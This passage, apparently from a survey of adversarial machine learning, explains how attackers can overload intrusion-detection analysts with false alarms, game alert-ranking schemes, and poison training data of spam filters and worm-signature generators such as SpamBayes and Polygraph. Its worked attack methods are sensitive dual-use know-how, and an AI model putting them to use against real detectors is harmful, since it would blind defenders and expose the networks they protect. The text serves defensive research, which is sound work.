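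The usual shortcut connects noise to a label, and an anomaly detector may have no labels. The method may still work, since *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites successful attacks on contrastive learning, in which a model learns without labels by comparing examples. For an autoencoder such as those in Kitsune, the equivalent might be noise that makes recorded traffic unusually easy to reconstruct. The detector could then reconstruct ordinary traffic poorly and raise false alarms, but this is speculation.

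Network data would also be harder to alter than photographs. Any pixel in a photograph can be changed slightly, but the features of a network connection depend on one another and on the traffic that produced them. The noise would have to be in the training records and absent from the traffic the detector later scores, because a detector that had learned to rely on the noise would still work if live traffic contained it too. An attacker with access to stored records could add the noise only to those records. An attacker who could only send traffic would have to stop sending altered traffic after training, and would rarely control enough of a network's normal activity to leave the detector without clean examples.

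## Why false alarms make a detector unusable

A detector that has lost part of its training data, or learned little from it, may still catch most intrusions while raising many more false alarms. Whether it is still usable depends on how rare intrusions are and how quickly analysts can check alarms. On a large network, an attacker may need to add only about a hundred false alarms a day to give one analyst more than they can check.

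### Rare intrusions and the share of alarms that are real

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of them intrusions, and a detector catches 90% of the intrusions. The detector raises 18 true alarms a day, but the number of false alarms depends on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
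| 0.001% | 10 | 64% | 99.999% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 15% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.8% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 99% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector classifies about 99.9% of events correctly, yet an analyst has to open about 57 alarms to find one intrusion. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because nearly all events are harmless, and even a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate.

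If *p* is the share of events that are intrusions, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is 0.00002, so half of the alarms are real only if the false-positive rate *f* is about 0.0018%. Better detection would hardly help, because if *f* were 0.1%, catching all 20 intrusions would raise the share of real alarms from 1.8% to 2%.

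The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection. People commit what he called the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are. Two decades later, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) still consider the fallacy a main cause of analysts' overload in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 publications.

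Twenty intrusions a day is also a generous assumption. The supercomputing centre that Yang, Chen and colleagues studied had 11 successful attacks in four years, while its network monitoring produced 115 million alerts.

An attacker needs to cause only 900 extra false alarms a day, or 0.09% of the network's events, to raise the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 0.1%. They could do this by poisoning the training data or by sending harmless inputs that look suspicious. The detector would still flag the same 18 intrusions.

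### How a backlog forms

Queueing theory shows how long alarms wait when analysts are nearly at capacity. The simplest standard model, called M/M/1, has one analyst who takes alarms in the order they arrive. Alarms arrive independently at random, at an average rate of λ an hour. Investigations vary randomly in length (following an exponential distribution), and the analyst can complete an average of μ an hour. The analyst never tires, skips an alarm or gives up. As long as λ is below μ, the average wait before an investigation starts is

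*W* = λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

The table is for an analyst who can complete ten investigations an hour. The last column gives the chance that an alarm waits more than two hours, which might be long enough for an intruder to finish.

| Alarms an hour | Average wait | Chance of waiting over two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | practically none |
| 8 | 24 minutes | 1.5% |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 12% |
| 9.5 | 1 hour 54 minutes | 35% |
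| 10 | grows without limit | approaches 100% |

Alarms have to wait even when the analyst has spare capacity, because several may arrive close together, and the analyst can't save time from an earlier quiet hour to deal with them. Near the analyst's limit, a small increase in alarms makes the wait much longer. Going from eight alarms an hour to nine more than doubles the average wait.

In the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 0.01% produces 118 alarms a day, or about five an hour. One analyst can handle these, and each alarm waits about six minutes on average. The analyst can handle at most 240 alarms a day, so an attacker who adds 122 false alarms a day makes the backlog grow without limit. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 42 alarms an hour, and at least five analysts have to be on duty day and night. With 40-hour weeks, that takes about 21 people.

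A backlog also outlasts the flood that caused it. Suppose an analyst can review ten alarms an hour and normally receives eight. If an attacker raises this to 20 for six hours, the backlog grows by ten an hour, to about 60 alarms. Afterwards the analyst can reduce it by only two an hour, so clearing it takes about 30 hours. An intruder could wait until the flood has stopped and still have hours before anyone opens the alarm about the intrusion.

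Real alarms often come in bursts, which makes waits longer than the model predicts. But an analyst who recognises that one faulty program caused 50 alarms can close them together. Ndichu and colleagues cite more detailed models that include staffing and limits on analysts' capacity, though researchers have tested several of them only in simulation.

### What studies of analysts have found

In the queue model, analysts judge the last alarm of a shift as accurately as the first. Many people in the industry believe that false alarms also make analysts careless or distrustful, but most of the evidence is analysts' own accounts of their work.

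Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, while four did not. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and did not claim statistical significance. Only two survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the answers mostly concern other kinds of detector.

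The 99% in the title is not a measured rate but comes from one lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these alarms were benign triggers rather than tool errors. Another interviewee had a customer who sold drop-leaf or similar folding tables. Each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is a database command that attackers use to delete data. The centre couldn't turn the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

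This distinction may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Kokulu and colleagues reported in 2019 that analysts did not see false positives as a significant problem. An analyst who counts only a tool's mistakes will give a lower figure than one who counts every alarm that led nowhere. An attacker could overload analysts with either kind of alarm.

The interviews also suggest that people, as well as the detector, can add to analysts' workload. Analysts at companies that monitor other organisations' networks described pressure to report anything suspicious, partly for fear of looking incompetent. At one centre, analysts investigated a surge of unusual traffic and then discovered that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

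In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked twelve full-time analysts at one European security operations centre to judge six cases each from their own workplace, four false alarms and two real threats. Each analyst had their usual tools and 30 minutes, or about five minutes per case. They judged 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), but gave a correct explanation in only 22 of those 60.

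The real threats were harder to recognise than that average suggests. Nine analysts recognised a connection to a server that controls malicious software, and ten recognised a malicious script. Of the 24 decisions about these threats, four were wrong and one was left unanswered. Security software had already blocked both threats, which may have made them look less urgent. One of the weakest performers explained a decision by writing that the action "was prevented, it is OK".

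The analysts made these errors with only six cases to judge, a third of them real threats, which is a much higher share than in ordinary work. The study gives a rough idea of how often analysts misjudge an alarm that they open, but it did not vary the number of alarms, so it can't show whether having many more alarms makes their judgement worse.

The term "alert fatigue" makes this question less clear because people use it for long queues, boredom, distrust and poor decisions. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*, for example, reports a survey by the security vendor Vectra in which practitioners said that false positives caused burnout and let real threats slip through. The survey recorded their opinions and did not count the threats they missed.

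Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue more precisely. They say it occurs when at least one of three quantities exceeds what an organisation can tolerate:

- the share of harmless alarms that analysts judge to be malicious
- the share of all alarms on which analysts reach no decision
- the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift, *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*)

Only the last of these measures anything like tiredness. The share of alarms left without a decision can rise simply because analysts don't have time to open them all. As evidence that accuracy falls when there are many false positives, Ndichu and colleagues cite reports from practitioners and the perceptions that Alahmadi and colleagues collected. A researcher could measure the effect by giving comparable groups of analysts the same real threats mixed with different numbers of false alarms, then counting the threats each group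 missed.

An attacker doesn't need analysts to become tired or distrustful, however. Too many alarms will delay investigations even if everyone's judgement stays perfect.

### Filtering, grouping and ranking alarms

Organisations can try to reduce the number of alarms analysts see by using a filter that learns from analysts' past decisions and removes alarms that are probably harmless. According to Ndichu and colleagues, operators typically want such a filter to remove less than 2% of true alarms. In the example with 1,018 alarms a day, a filter that removed 90% of the false alarms and 2% of the true ones would leave about 118, few enough for one analyst. It would also hide a detected intrusion about once every three days.

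Aggregation combines alarms that seem to have the same cause, such as a series of failed logins from one address, so that an analyst can handle them as one incident. DeepCASE, a 2022 system, groups alarms by the events that came before them and asks analysts to label whole groups. In its evaluation, it reduced their workload by more than 90%. Ndichu and colleagues, who describe the system in their survey, warn that an attacker could in theory interfere with the grouping by injecting events.

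Prioritisation keeps all the alarms and puts the most worrying ones first. This helps only if the order is good, because a team that can open only 10% of its alarms will never see the rest.

#### Risk-based alerting

Risk-based alerting, which practitioners have used since about 2018, looks for combinations of alarms. A crashing document reader, a new user account and a large upload might each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day could mean somebody has broken in and is stealing files. The system adds up the risk for each computer or user and flags it for investigation when the total passes a limit.

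Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic evaluation. They turned the method into a ranking of individual alarms, based on five assumptions about which are more likely to be real:

- The rule that raised the alarm has a high severity level.
- Many alarms concern the same computer within a short time.
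- Alarms of several different types concern the same computer.
- This type of alarm is rare.
- This type of alarm doesn't recur at regular intervals.

Every alarm gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of the five assumptions, and a weighted average of these scores determines its rank. Uetz and colleagues tested the ranking on eight datasets. They set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven, to avoid tuning the ranking to the data they tested it on.

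The combined ranking had an average probability of 0.92 of placing a randomly chosen real alarm above a randomly chosen false one, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.5 for a random order. The variety of alarm types was the most useful single assumption, while rarity and irregular timing did not do significantly better than chance on their own.

How alarms are ranked can matter a great deal to a busy team. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alarms were real. The top 10% of the combined ranking included 43 of them, compared with about 29 when alarms were ranked by severity. In another dataset, 51 of 1,819 alarms were real. The top 10% of the combined ranking included 50 of them, compared with about eight when ranked by severity.

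The best version ranks each alarm using the alarms before and after it, so with a one-hour window it must wait 30 minutes for later data. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alarms, the average fell to 0.75, barely above the average for ranking by severity. Only one of the eight datasets recorded the activity of real employees and customers, and even there the researchers simulated the attack. They did not test whether the ranking helped analysts in practice.

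#### Ranking by severity and confidence

Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, proposes a ranking for detectors that are unsure of their own decisions. Each alarm gets the score

*R* = *c* + κσ log₁₀ *h*,

where *c* is the severity of the suspected attack, adjusted for the importance of the target, and σ is the uncertainty about that severity. The reliability *h* lies between 0 and 1 and reflects both the detector's past performance on this type of attack and its confidence in the alarm. Since log *h* is never positive, doubtful alarms move down the ranking. The operator chooses κ, which controls how far they move.

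Moran tested this on CICIDS2017, using a deliberately weakened detector that caught only about 11% of attacks in validation. On a quality scale where 1 is perfect, the top 100 places in the ranking scored 0.9963 with the new method, 0.8215 with an equal mixture of severity and confidence, and 1 with severity alone. The quality measure gives more weight to severe attacks, so it favours rankings based on severity. With a better detector, the new method had a small advantage over severity in the top ten places, but no statistically reliable advantage in the top 500.

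#### Alarms that someone causes on purpose

Neither evaluation tested an attacker who causes alarms deliberately. Moran either raised or lowered all the detector's confidence scores by 15%, or added random noise to them. An attacker could instead imitate a severe, well-known attack on an important machine. The formula would give the resulting alarm high severity, low uncertainty and probably high reliability, so it would rank near the top.

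Uetz and colleagues describe, but don't test, an intruder who distracts defenders by noisily attacking a web server while moving quietly through another part of the network. They don't count this against risk-based alerting because they think the distraction would work equally well without such alerting. That seems right if the team already ranks alarms by severity, since the intruder can choose a distraction that looks severe, but it doesn't hold for a team that opens alarms in random order.

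In the dataset with 9,186 alarms, a team that can open 919 of them, or 10%, would find 43 of the 44 real alarms using risk-based alerting. In the worst case, an attacker adds 919 false alarms that all rank above the real ones, and the team finds none. A team that opened alarms at random would expect to find about four with or without the attack. Risk-based alerting is therefore much better when nobody is manipulating it, but it gives an attacker a way to push real alarms below the ones the team opens. Under its two most useful assumptions, alarms rank higher when one computer produces many of different types, and an attacker can cause this deliberately.

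Combining ranking with aggregation could help, because aggregation might merge 919 alarms about one web server into a single incident. An attacker could respond by spreading the alarms over many computers. Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of alarm filters in real use seldom report standard defences against adversaries, so operators have little evidence about which combination would withstand an attack.

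### How an operator's response leads to misses

An operator who can't keep up with the alarms may raise the alarm threshold, leave alarms unopened or turn the detector off. Each response reduces the work but also lets through intrusions that the detector would have helped to stop.

The table uses the earlier example of a network with 20 intrusions a day, a detection rate of 90% and 118 alarms. An attacker adds 900 false alarms, and the team can open 240 alarms a day. Analysts are assumed to recognise every real alarm they open.

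| Situation | Intrusions that analysts find | Intrusions that they miss |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18 | 2 |
| Attack, operator raises the threshold | 10 | 10 |
| Attack, analysts open 240 alarms at random | 4 | 16 |
| Attack, operator turns the detector off | 0 | 20 |

#### Raising the threshold

The figure of ten for a higher threshold depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of harmless events follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A false-positive rate of 0.01% then requires a threshold of about 3.7. If the scores of intrusions have the same spread, they must average about 5 for the detector to catch 90% of intrusions.

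Suppose the attacker's 900 inputs all score just under 5. The operator can stop these false alarms by raising the threshold to 5, which also removes almost all ordinary false alarms. But half of all intrusions also score below 5, so the detection rate falls to 50%. If the attacker can craft inputs that score just under 7, stopping those alarms reduces the detection rate to about 2%. The attacker can therefore strongly influence the threshold without knowing anything about the intrusions the detector will miss as a result.

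The damage lasts as long as the threshold stays high. When the flood stops, the operator sees few alarms and may conclude that the new setting works. Replaying known intrusions through the detector at the new threshold would reveal the loss in detection.

#### Leaving alarms unopened

A team that opens 240 of 1,018 alarms at random will see about 24% of the real ones, or about four of the 18 intrusions the detector flagged. This makes the effective detection rate about 21%. If the team instead works through the alarms in order, it will eventually reach the real ones, but perhaps days after the intruder has left.

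Ndichu and colleagues describe teams that look only at alarms with high severity scores or write broad rules to suppress whole categories. These habits work well against ordinary noise, but an intruder can take advantage of the alarms they ignore. If a flood of false alarms leads the team to hide all alarms about failed logins, an intruder can then guess passwords without anyone seeing the alarms. A rule with an expiry date that covered only the computers that caused the flood would hide less.

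The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target shows how harmful it can be to ignore an alarm. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a new detection system recognised the thieves' malware and raised an alarm. Target's security centre in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, but this explanation has not been established. Nothing in their account suggests that the thieves had caused false alarms beforehand.

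#### Turning the detector off

Turning the whole detector off stops the flood completely but leaves the network with only its other defences. In the example, misses rise from two a day to 20. An operator might turn it off only during the flood, but the attacker can choose when to start a flood and break in while the detector is off.

Operators can also disable part of a system, such as one rule, one sensor or its automatic response. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because false positives have made them distrust their tools, and a wrong decision could interrupt the business. With only alarms enabled, every real detection has to wait for an analyst. Target's system could have deleted the malware automatically, but the company's security staff had turned that function off.

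## Poisoned training that turns normal activity into alarms

An attacker can cause false alarms by adding examples to a detector's training data. Once trained on them, the detector flags other people's harmless activity without the attacker sending anything more. The best-known attack targeted SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

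The attacker writes the body of each message but not the headers, and does not control how the victim organisation labels it. The organisation correctly labels the messages as spam. They reach the training data because the organisation regularly retrains its filter, perhaps every week, on all the mail it has received. If it retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker also has to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

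### How ordinary words become signs of spam

SpamBayes gives every word *w* a score based on four counts:

*P*(*w*) = *N*_H *N*_S(*w*) / (*N*_H *N*_S(*w*) + *N*_S *N*_H(*w*)).

*N*_S and *N*_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and *N*_S(*w*) and *N*_H(*w*) are the numbers that contain the word. The score is 0 for a word that appears only in legitimate mail, 1 for a word that appears only in spam, and 0.5 for a word that is equally common in both. Scores for rare words are unreliable, so SpamBayes pulls them towards a default value *x*:

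*f*(*w*) = (*s x* + *N*(*w*) *P*(*w*)) / (*s* + *N*(*w*)),

where *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word and *s* is the weight of the default.

Suppose an engineering firm trains the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, with *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. The word "turbine" appears in ten of the legitimate messages and in no spam, so *P* is 0 and *f* is about 0.05. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages that each contain a whole dictionary. After retraining,

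*P*("turbine") = (5,000 × 101) / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 10) ≈ 0.91,

and *f* is about 0.90. The word was strong evidence of legitimate mail and is now strong evidence of spam.

The scores of common words change less. If "meeting" appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.23. But most words in a language are rare, and names and technical terms often help a filter recognise legitimate mail. The attacker's 101 messages only have to outnumber the few training messages that contain each rare word, not all 10,000.

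To score a whole message *E*, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are farthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines them with a statistical test:

*I*(*E*) = (1 + *H*(*E*) − *S*(*E*)) / 2.

*H* is close to 1 when the word scores are high, and *S* is close to 1 when they are low. With the default settings, the filter labels a message legitimate if *I* is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. For example, a legitimate message that the filter judges on ten words like "turbine" and ten like "meeting" has an *I* of practically 0 before the attack and about 0.87 afterwards, so its label changes from legitimate to "unsure". With a few more rare words, the message would go to the spam folder.

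Nelson and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word in an attack message, because adding one word doesn't change the score of any other, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. A dictionary is a good choice because it is a practical approximation of every possible word.

### How much legitimate mail the filter lost

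The 2008 experiments used real mail, mostly from the energy company Enron, with added spam. One attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. These words included slang and common misspellings. With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages containing the Usenet words made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

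Barreno and colleagues repeated the attacks in 2010 with about 1,000 training messages, so 1% was only about ten attack messages. One attack in the table uses every possible word, which no real attacker could do.

| Attack | Legitimate mail accepted | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
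| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

Unsure messages also take up the user's time. If the mail program moves them to a separate folder, the user has to search it for anything important. If it leaves them in the inbox, the filter has saved the user no time.

The attacks also made the filter catch more spam, because they raised the scores of words that appear in both spam and legitimate mail. The filter's detection rate and false-positive rate both rose, so anyone who measured only the detection rate would have concluded that the filter had improved.

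The attacker also supplied more of the training data than the figure of 1% suggests, because each attack message contained about as many words as a novel. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, those with the Usenet words contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86% of all the words in the set.

A limit on message length would therefore force the attacker to send many more messages. In the engineering firm's example, about 16 full-length messages push the score of "turbine" above 0.6, where it starts to count as evidence of spam. Suppose the filter reads only 1,000 different words from each message and the attacker spreads 90,000 words evenly over many messages. Each word then appears in about one attack message in 90, and the attacker needs about 1,900 messages to have the same effect on "turbine". An attacker who knows something about the victim's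 work can send far fewer by using a shorter list of relevant words.

### Blocking one expected message

An attacker with more specific knowledge can try to block a single message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids. The contractor sends spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. After retraining, the filter associates those words with spam. The attacker doesn't need a dictionary, and other mail is largely unaffected.

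The 2010 experiments measured how much of the message the attacker has to guess. Attack messages again made up 1% of about 1,000 training messages, and the results are averages over 35 attacks.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target accepted | Target marked unsure | Target marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
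| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

Partial guesses work because the attack raises the scores of the guessed words a lot and lowers those of the other words only slightly. When the attacker guesses half the words correctly, the filter rarely accepts the target message but usually marks it as unsure instead of spam. Whether the customer sees the bid depends on how the mail program handles unsure messages.

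The 2008 results look weaker. With 5,000 training messages, 100 attack messages that contained half of the target's words caused a misclassification only 32% of the time, even though the attacker's share of the data was twice as large. The difference may be partly due to how misclassifications were counted. If the 32% includes only targets marked as spam, it is close to the 23% in the table. In another 2008 test, the attacker sent 300 messages, about 6% of the training data, and guessed 30% of the words, which changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets.

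### Worm signatures that match normal traffic

Around the same time, other researchers attacked systems that automatically write detection rules, called signatures. A worm is a program that spreads between computers without human help, often faster than people can write signatures for it. Automatic signature generators collect suspicious network traffic, find byte strings that recur in it, and turn them into rules for blocking the worm. If an attacker can influence the choice of strings, the rules may block other traffic instead.

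Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to make a signature generator block legitimate traffic on the network it protects. Barreno and colleagues describe how this works against Autograph, a 2004 generator that treats any computer that scans the network for other machines as infected. The attacker scans the network from one computer, so Autograph starts to learn from that computer's traffic. The computer then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests for a particular service. Autograph finds the pattern these packets share and writes a rule that blocks everyone's access to the service.

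The attacker controls only their own computer's traffic, but the rule applies to everyone. The system enforces it automatically, so there is no analyst to overload. An obvious precaution is to test each new rule on recorded normal traffic and reject those that block too much of it. In *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), Chung and Mok argued that this test isn't enough when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and described two attacks it can't stop.

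#### Fake traffic alongside the worm

Polygraph, a 2005 research system, generates signatures for worms that change most of their code with each copy. Such a worm still needs a few fixed bytes to exploit its target. Polygraph looks for these byte strings and can combine them into three kinds of signature. Two require all the chosen strings to be present, and one of these also requires them to be in a certain order. The third, a Bayes signature, adds up a score for each string and blocks traffic whose total exceeds a threshold.

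Polygraph's designers reported that it could cope with accidental noise even if 80% of the suspicious traffic had nothing to do with the worm. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, tested deliberate noise from a worm that sends one or two fake messages with each real copy of itself. Each fake contains some random strings from the copy it accompanies but not the bytes the worm needs. When Polygraph groups similar traffic, it tends to pair each copy with its own fake and base the signature on the random strings they share. The next copy contains different random strings, so the signature misses it.

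A different trick defeats the Bayes signature. Polygraph gives each string *t* the score

λ(*t*) = ln( *P*(*t* | suspicious) / *P*(*t* | normal) ).

If half of the suspicious messages contain the worm's invariant string but only 7 in 100,000 normal ones do, the string scores ln(0.5 / 0.00007), or about 8.9. A piece of a browser's name that appears in half of the suspicious messages and 12% of normal ones scores only about 1.4. But the attacker can put many overlapping pieces of the name into the fake messages, and Polygraph scores each piece separately. A normal request that contains the whole name contains every piece, so with seven pieces it scores about 10, more than the worm's 8.9.

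No threshold can then separate the worm from those requests. In one experiment by Perdisci and colleagues, with one fake message per copy of the worm, the highest threshold that caught every copy also blocked 11.7% of normal traffic. The next higher threshold they tried missed every copy.

In the main test, an attack succeeded only if it defeated all three kinds of signature at once. With one fake message per copy, it succeeded in 44% of trials using one pair of common strings and 20% using another. With two fake messages per copy, those rates rose to 62% and 85%.

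#### Misleading examples with correct labels

Fake messages don't exploit anything, so a system could exclude them by running the software that the worm attacks and keeping only traffic that takes control of it. Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that accurate labels aren't enough. Their attacker adds misleading strings to the worm itself, so every suspicious example is a real worm.

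In the red herring attacks that Newsome and colleagues describe, a worm carries strings it doesn't need, and Polygraph includes them in the worm's signature. Later copies of the worm leave out some of these strings, so the signature misses those copies. In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, this increased the number infected from 4,990 to as many as 330,000. Newsome and colleagues also describe a "correlated outlier" attack that can cause false alarms.

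For this attack, the worm's author chooses a group of strings that usually appear together in a small share of normal traffic, such as one type of web request. Suppose there are ten strings, all ten appear together in 5% of normal requests, and each copy of the worm includes three of them at random. Each string is in 30% of worm copies and 5% of normal requests, so it multiplies the Bayes score by 6. (Newsome and colleagues multiply probability ratios, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.) The scores are then:

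- A normal request with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.
- A worm copy with three of them scores 6³ / 0.00007, or about 3 million, if its necessary bytes appear in 7 of every 100,000 normal requests.

The defender can either block 5% of legitimate requests along with the worm, or let those requests through and miss every copy of the worm. Collecting more copies doesn't help. The signature fails because Polygraph treats the strings as independent evidence, although they nearly always occur together in normal traffic.

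Newsome and colleagues calculated that the attack should work under a wide range of conditions but, as Nelson and colleagues pointed out, didn't evaluate it against a real system. The attacker has to guess how common the strings are in the defender's sample of normal traffic. Long before releasing the worm, a patient attacker can make this easier by sending harmless requests that contain unusual strings. Polygraph's designers had recommended using old recordings of normal traffic to keep new worms out of the sample, but this doesn't protect against strings the attacker planted earlier.

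Newsome and colleagues suggest that the attack would also work on spam filters. A spammer could write a message using phrases typical of job offers. If the user labels the message as spam, the filter may later block a real offer, and a user who foresees this may hesitate to label it.

They recommend observing which bytes let the worm take over a program and basing signatures on those instead. This would ignore strings the worm doesn't need, but the defender has to run a copy of the vulnerable software, which is harder to set up than a monitor that only reads passing traffic.

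### Choosing poisoned examples by optimisation

The attacks on SpamBayes and Polygraph exploit particular ways of scoring words or strings. A more general approach treats poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels, like the attacks that hide individual values:

max over *A*: Σ ℓ(*f*_θ*(*x*), *y*) over (*x*, *y*) in *V*,

where θ* = argmin over θ: Σ ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*) over (*x*, *y*) in *D* ∪ *A*.

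*D* is the defender's clean training data, *A* is the set of examples the attacker adds, and *V* is a separate set on which the attacker measures the damage. In the inner problem, the defender fits the model as well as possible to *D* and *A* together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses *A* to maximize the resulting model's error on *V*. Because every change to *A* changes the fitted model, the attacker usually can't solve the problem exactly. The attacker can approximate a solution by estimating how moving a poisoned example would change the error, moving it a little in the most harmful direction, refitting the model and repeating.

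*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio and colleagues, 2012) studies this kind of attack on a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. The boundary depends only on the training examples that lie closest to it or on the wrong side of it. A poisoned example has to become one of these to do any damage, but it can then shift the boundary for all inputs. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, and call the second assumption "generally, an unrealistic" one. A real attacker could substitute similar data. Assuming knowledge of the actual data gives a worst case, which is useful to a defender but doesn't show how well an attacker without that data would do.

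#### Total error and false alarms

An attack that maximises total error may cause few false alarms. Suppose *V* contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, and poisoning raises the error rate to 30%. The resulting 600 errors could be false alarms, missed detections or a mix of both. The table shows what two detectors with this error rate would do on the network from the earlier example, which has a million events a day and 20 intrusions.

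| Errors on the 2,000 examples | Intrusions caught each day | False alarms each day |
|---|---|---|
| 600 misses, no false positives | 8 | practically none |
| No misses, 600 false positives | 20 | about 600,000 |

The first detector raises few alarms but misses more than half of the intrusions, which helps intruders, and the second is unusable. If a study reports only overall accuracy on a balanced dataset, readers can't tell the two apart.

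An attacker who wants false alarms can put only harmless examples into *V*, so that every error is a false positive. The attack on SpamBayes is similarly designed to maximise the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. An attacker could also give *V* the same mixture of harmless and malicious examples as real traffic. Intrusions are so rare in real traffic that misses could add at most 20 errors per million events, so maximising total error would mostly mean causing false alarms.

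The result also depends on whether the defender resets the alarm threshold after training. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the poisoned data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. With these thresholds, the filter no longer marked any legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. However, it failed to catch most spam, marking almost all of it as unsure even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data.

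### How much training data an outsider could control

Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li about an attacker with arbitrary control over a share β of the training examples. In general, such an attacker can prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error rate of 1%, this is about 0.99% of the data. For 0.01%, roughly the false-positive rate that one analyst could handle in the earlier example, it is about 0.01%. The more accurate a detector has to be, the less poison it can tolerate in the worst case. But the proof concerns total error and assumes the attacker can choose both examples and labels, so it doesn't show that an outsider who controls 0.01% of the data could cause a flood of false alarms.

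How hard it is to supply 1% of the training data depends on how much data the defender collects. The table assumes the detector trains on 30 days of data.

| Ordinary examples in the training data | Attack examples needed for 1% | Attack examples per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | fewer than one |
| 10,000 | 101 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,101 | 337 |
| 30,000,000 | 303,030 | 10,101 |

Almost anyone could send a small organisation three e-mails a day. It would be much harder to send 337 novel-length messages a day without hitting limits on message size or on mail per sender. For the network with a million events a day, the attacker would need to produce one event about every nine seconds. A computer can do that easily, but the events help the attacker only if the detector's owners include outside traffic in the training data and the events resemble the activity the attack is meant to affect.

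The 50% or 67% of poisoned examples in Perdisci and colleagues' experiments may have been easier to achieve than 1%, although it looks far less realistic. Polygraph learned from a small pool of suspicious traffic, and the experiments used only five or ten copies of the worm. The attacker supplies those copies anyway and can program each one to send a fake message too. The attacker's share of the data that the detector uses to learn one category is therefore a better guide to feasibility than their share of all the data.

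Getting the right labels can be harder for an attacker than supplying enough data. The attacks on SpamBayes work only if the victim labels spam as spam, and the allergy attack works only if the system treats a scanning computer as suspicious. An attacker who needs harmless examples labelled as intrusions, or the reverse, usually needs access to the labelling process or control of a participant in shared training. In Demir and colleagues' vehicle simulation, for example, the attacker flipped every label on half of the vehicles that had data, but few outsiders could take over so many participants.

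The results on SpamBayes and Polygraph are old and don't measure how vulnerable a current product is. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues noted that some filters, such as SpamAssassin, already used a learner as only one part of a broader system. A filter that also considers the sender's reputation, for instance, might accept a legitimate message despite its poisoned word scores. Any detector that retrains on what strangers send it could still have the same weakness, but researchers would have to measure again how much poison is needed for each design.

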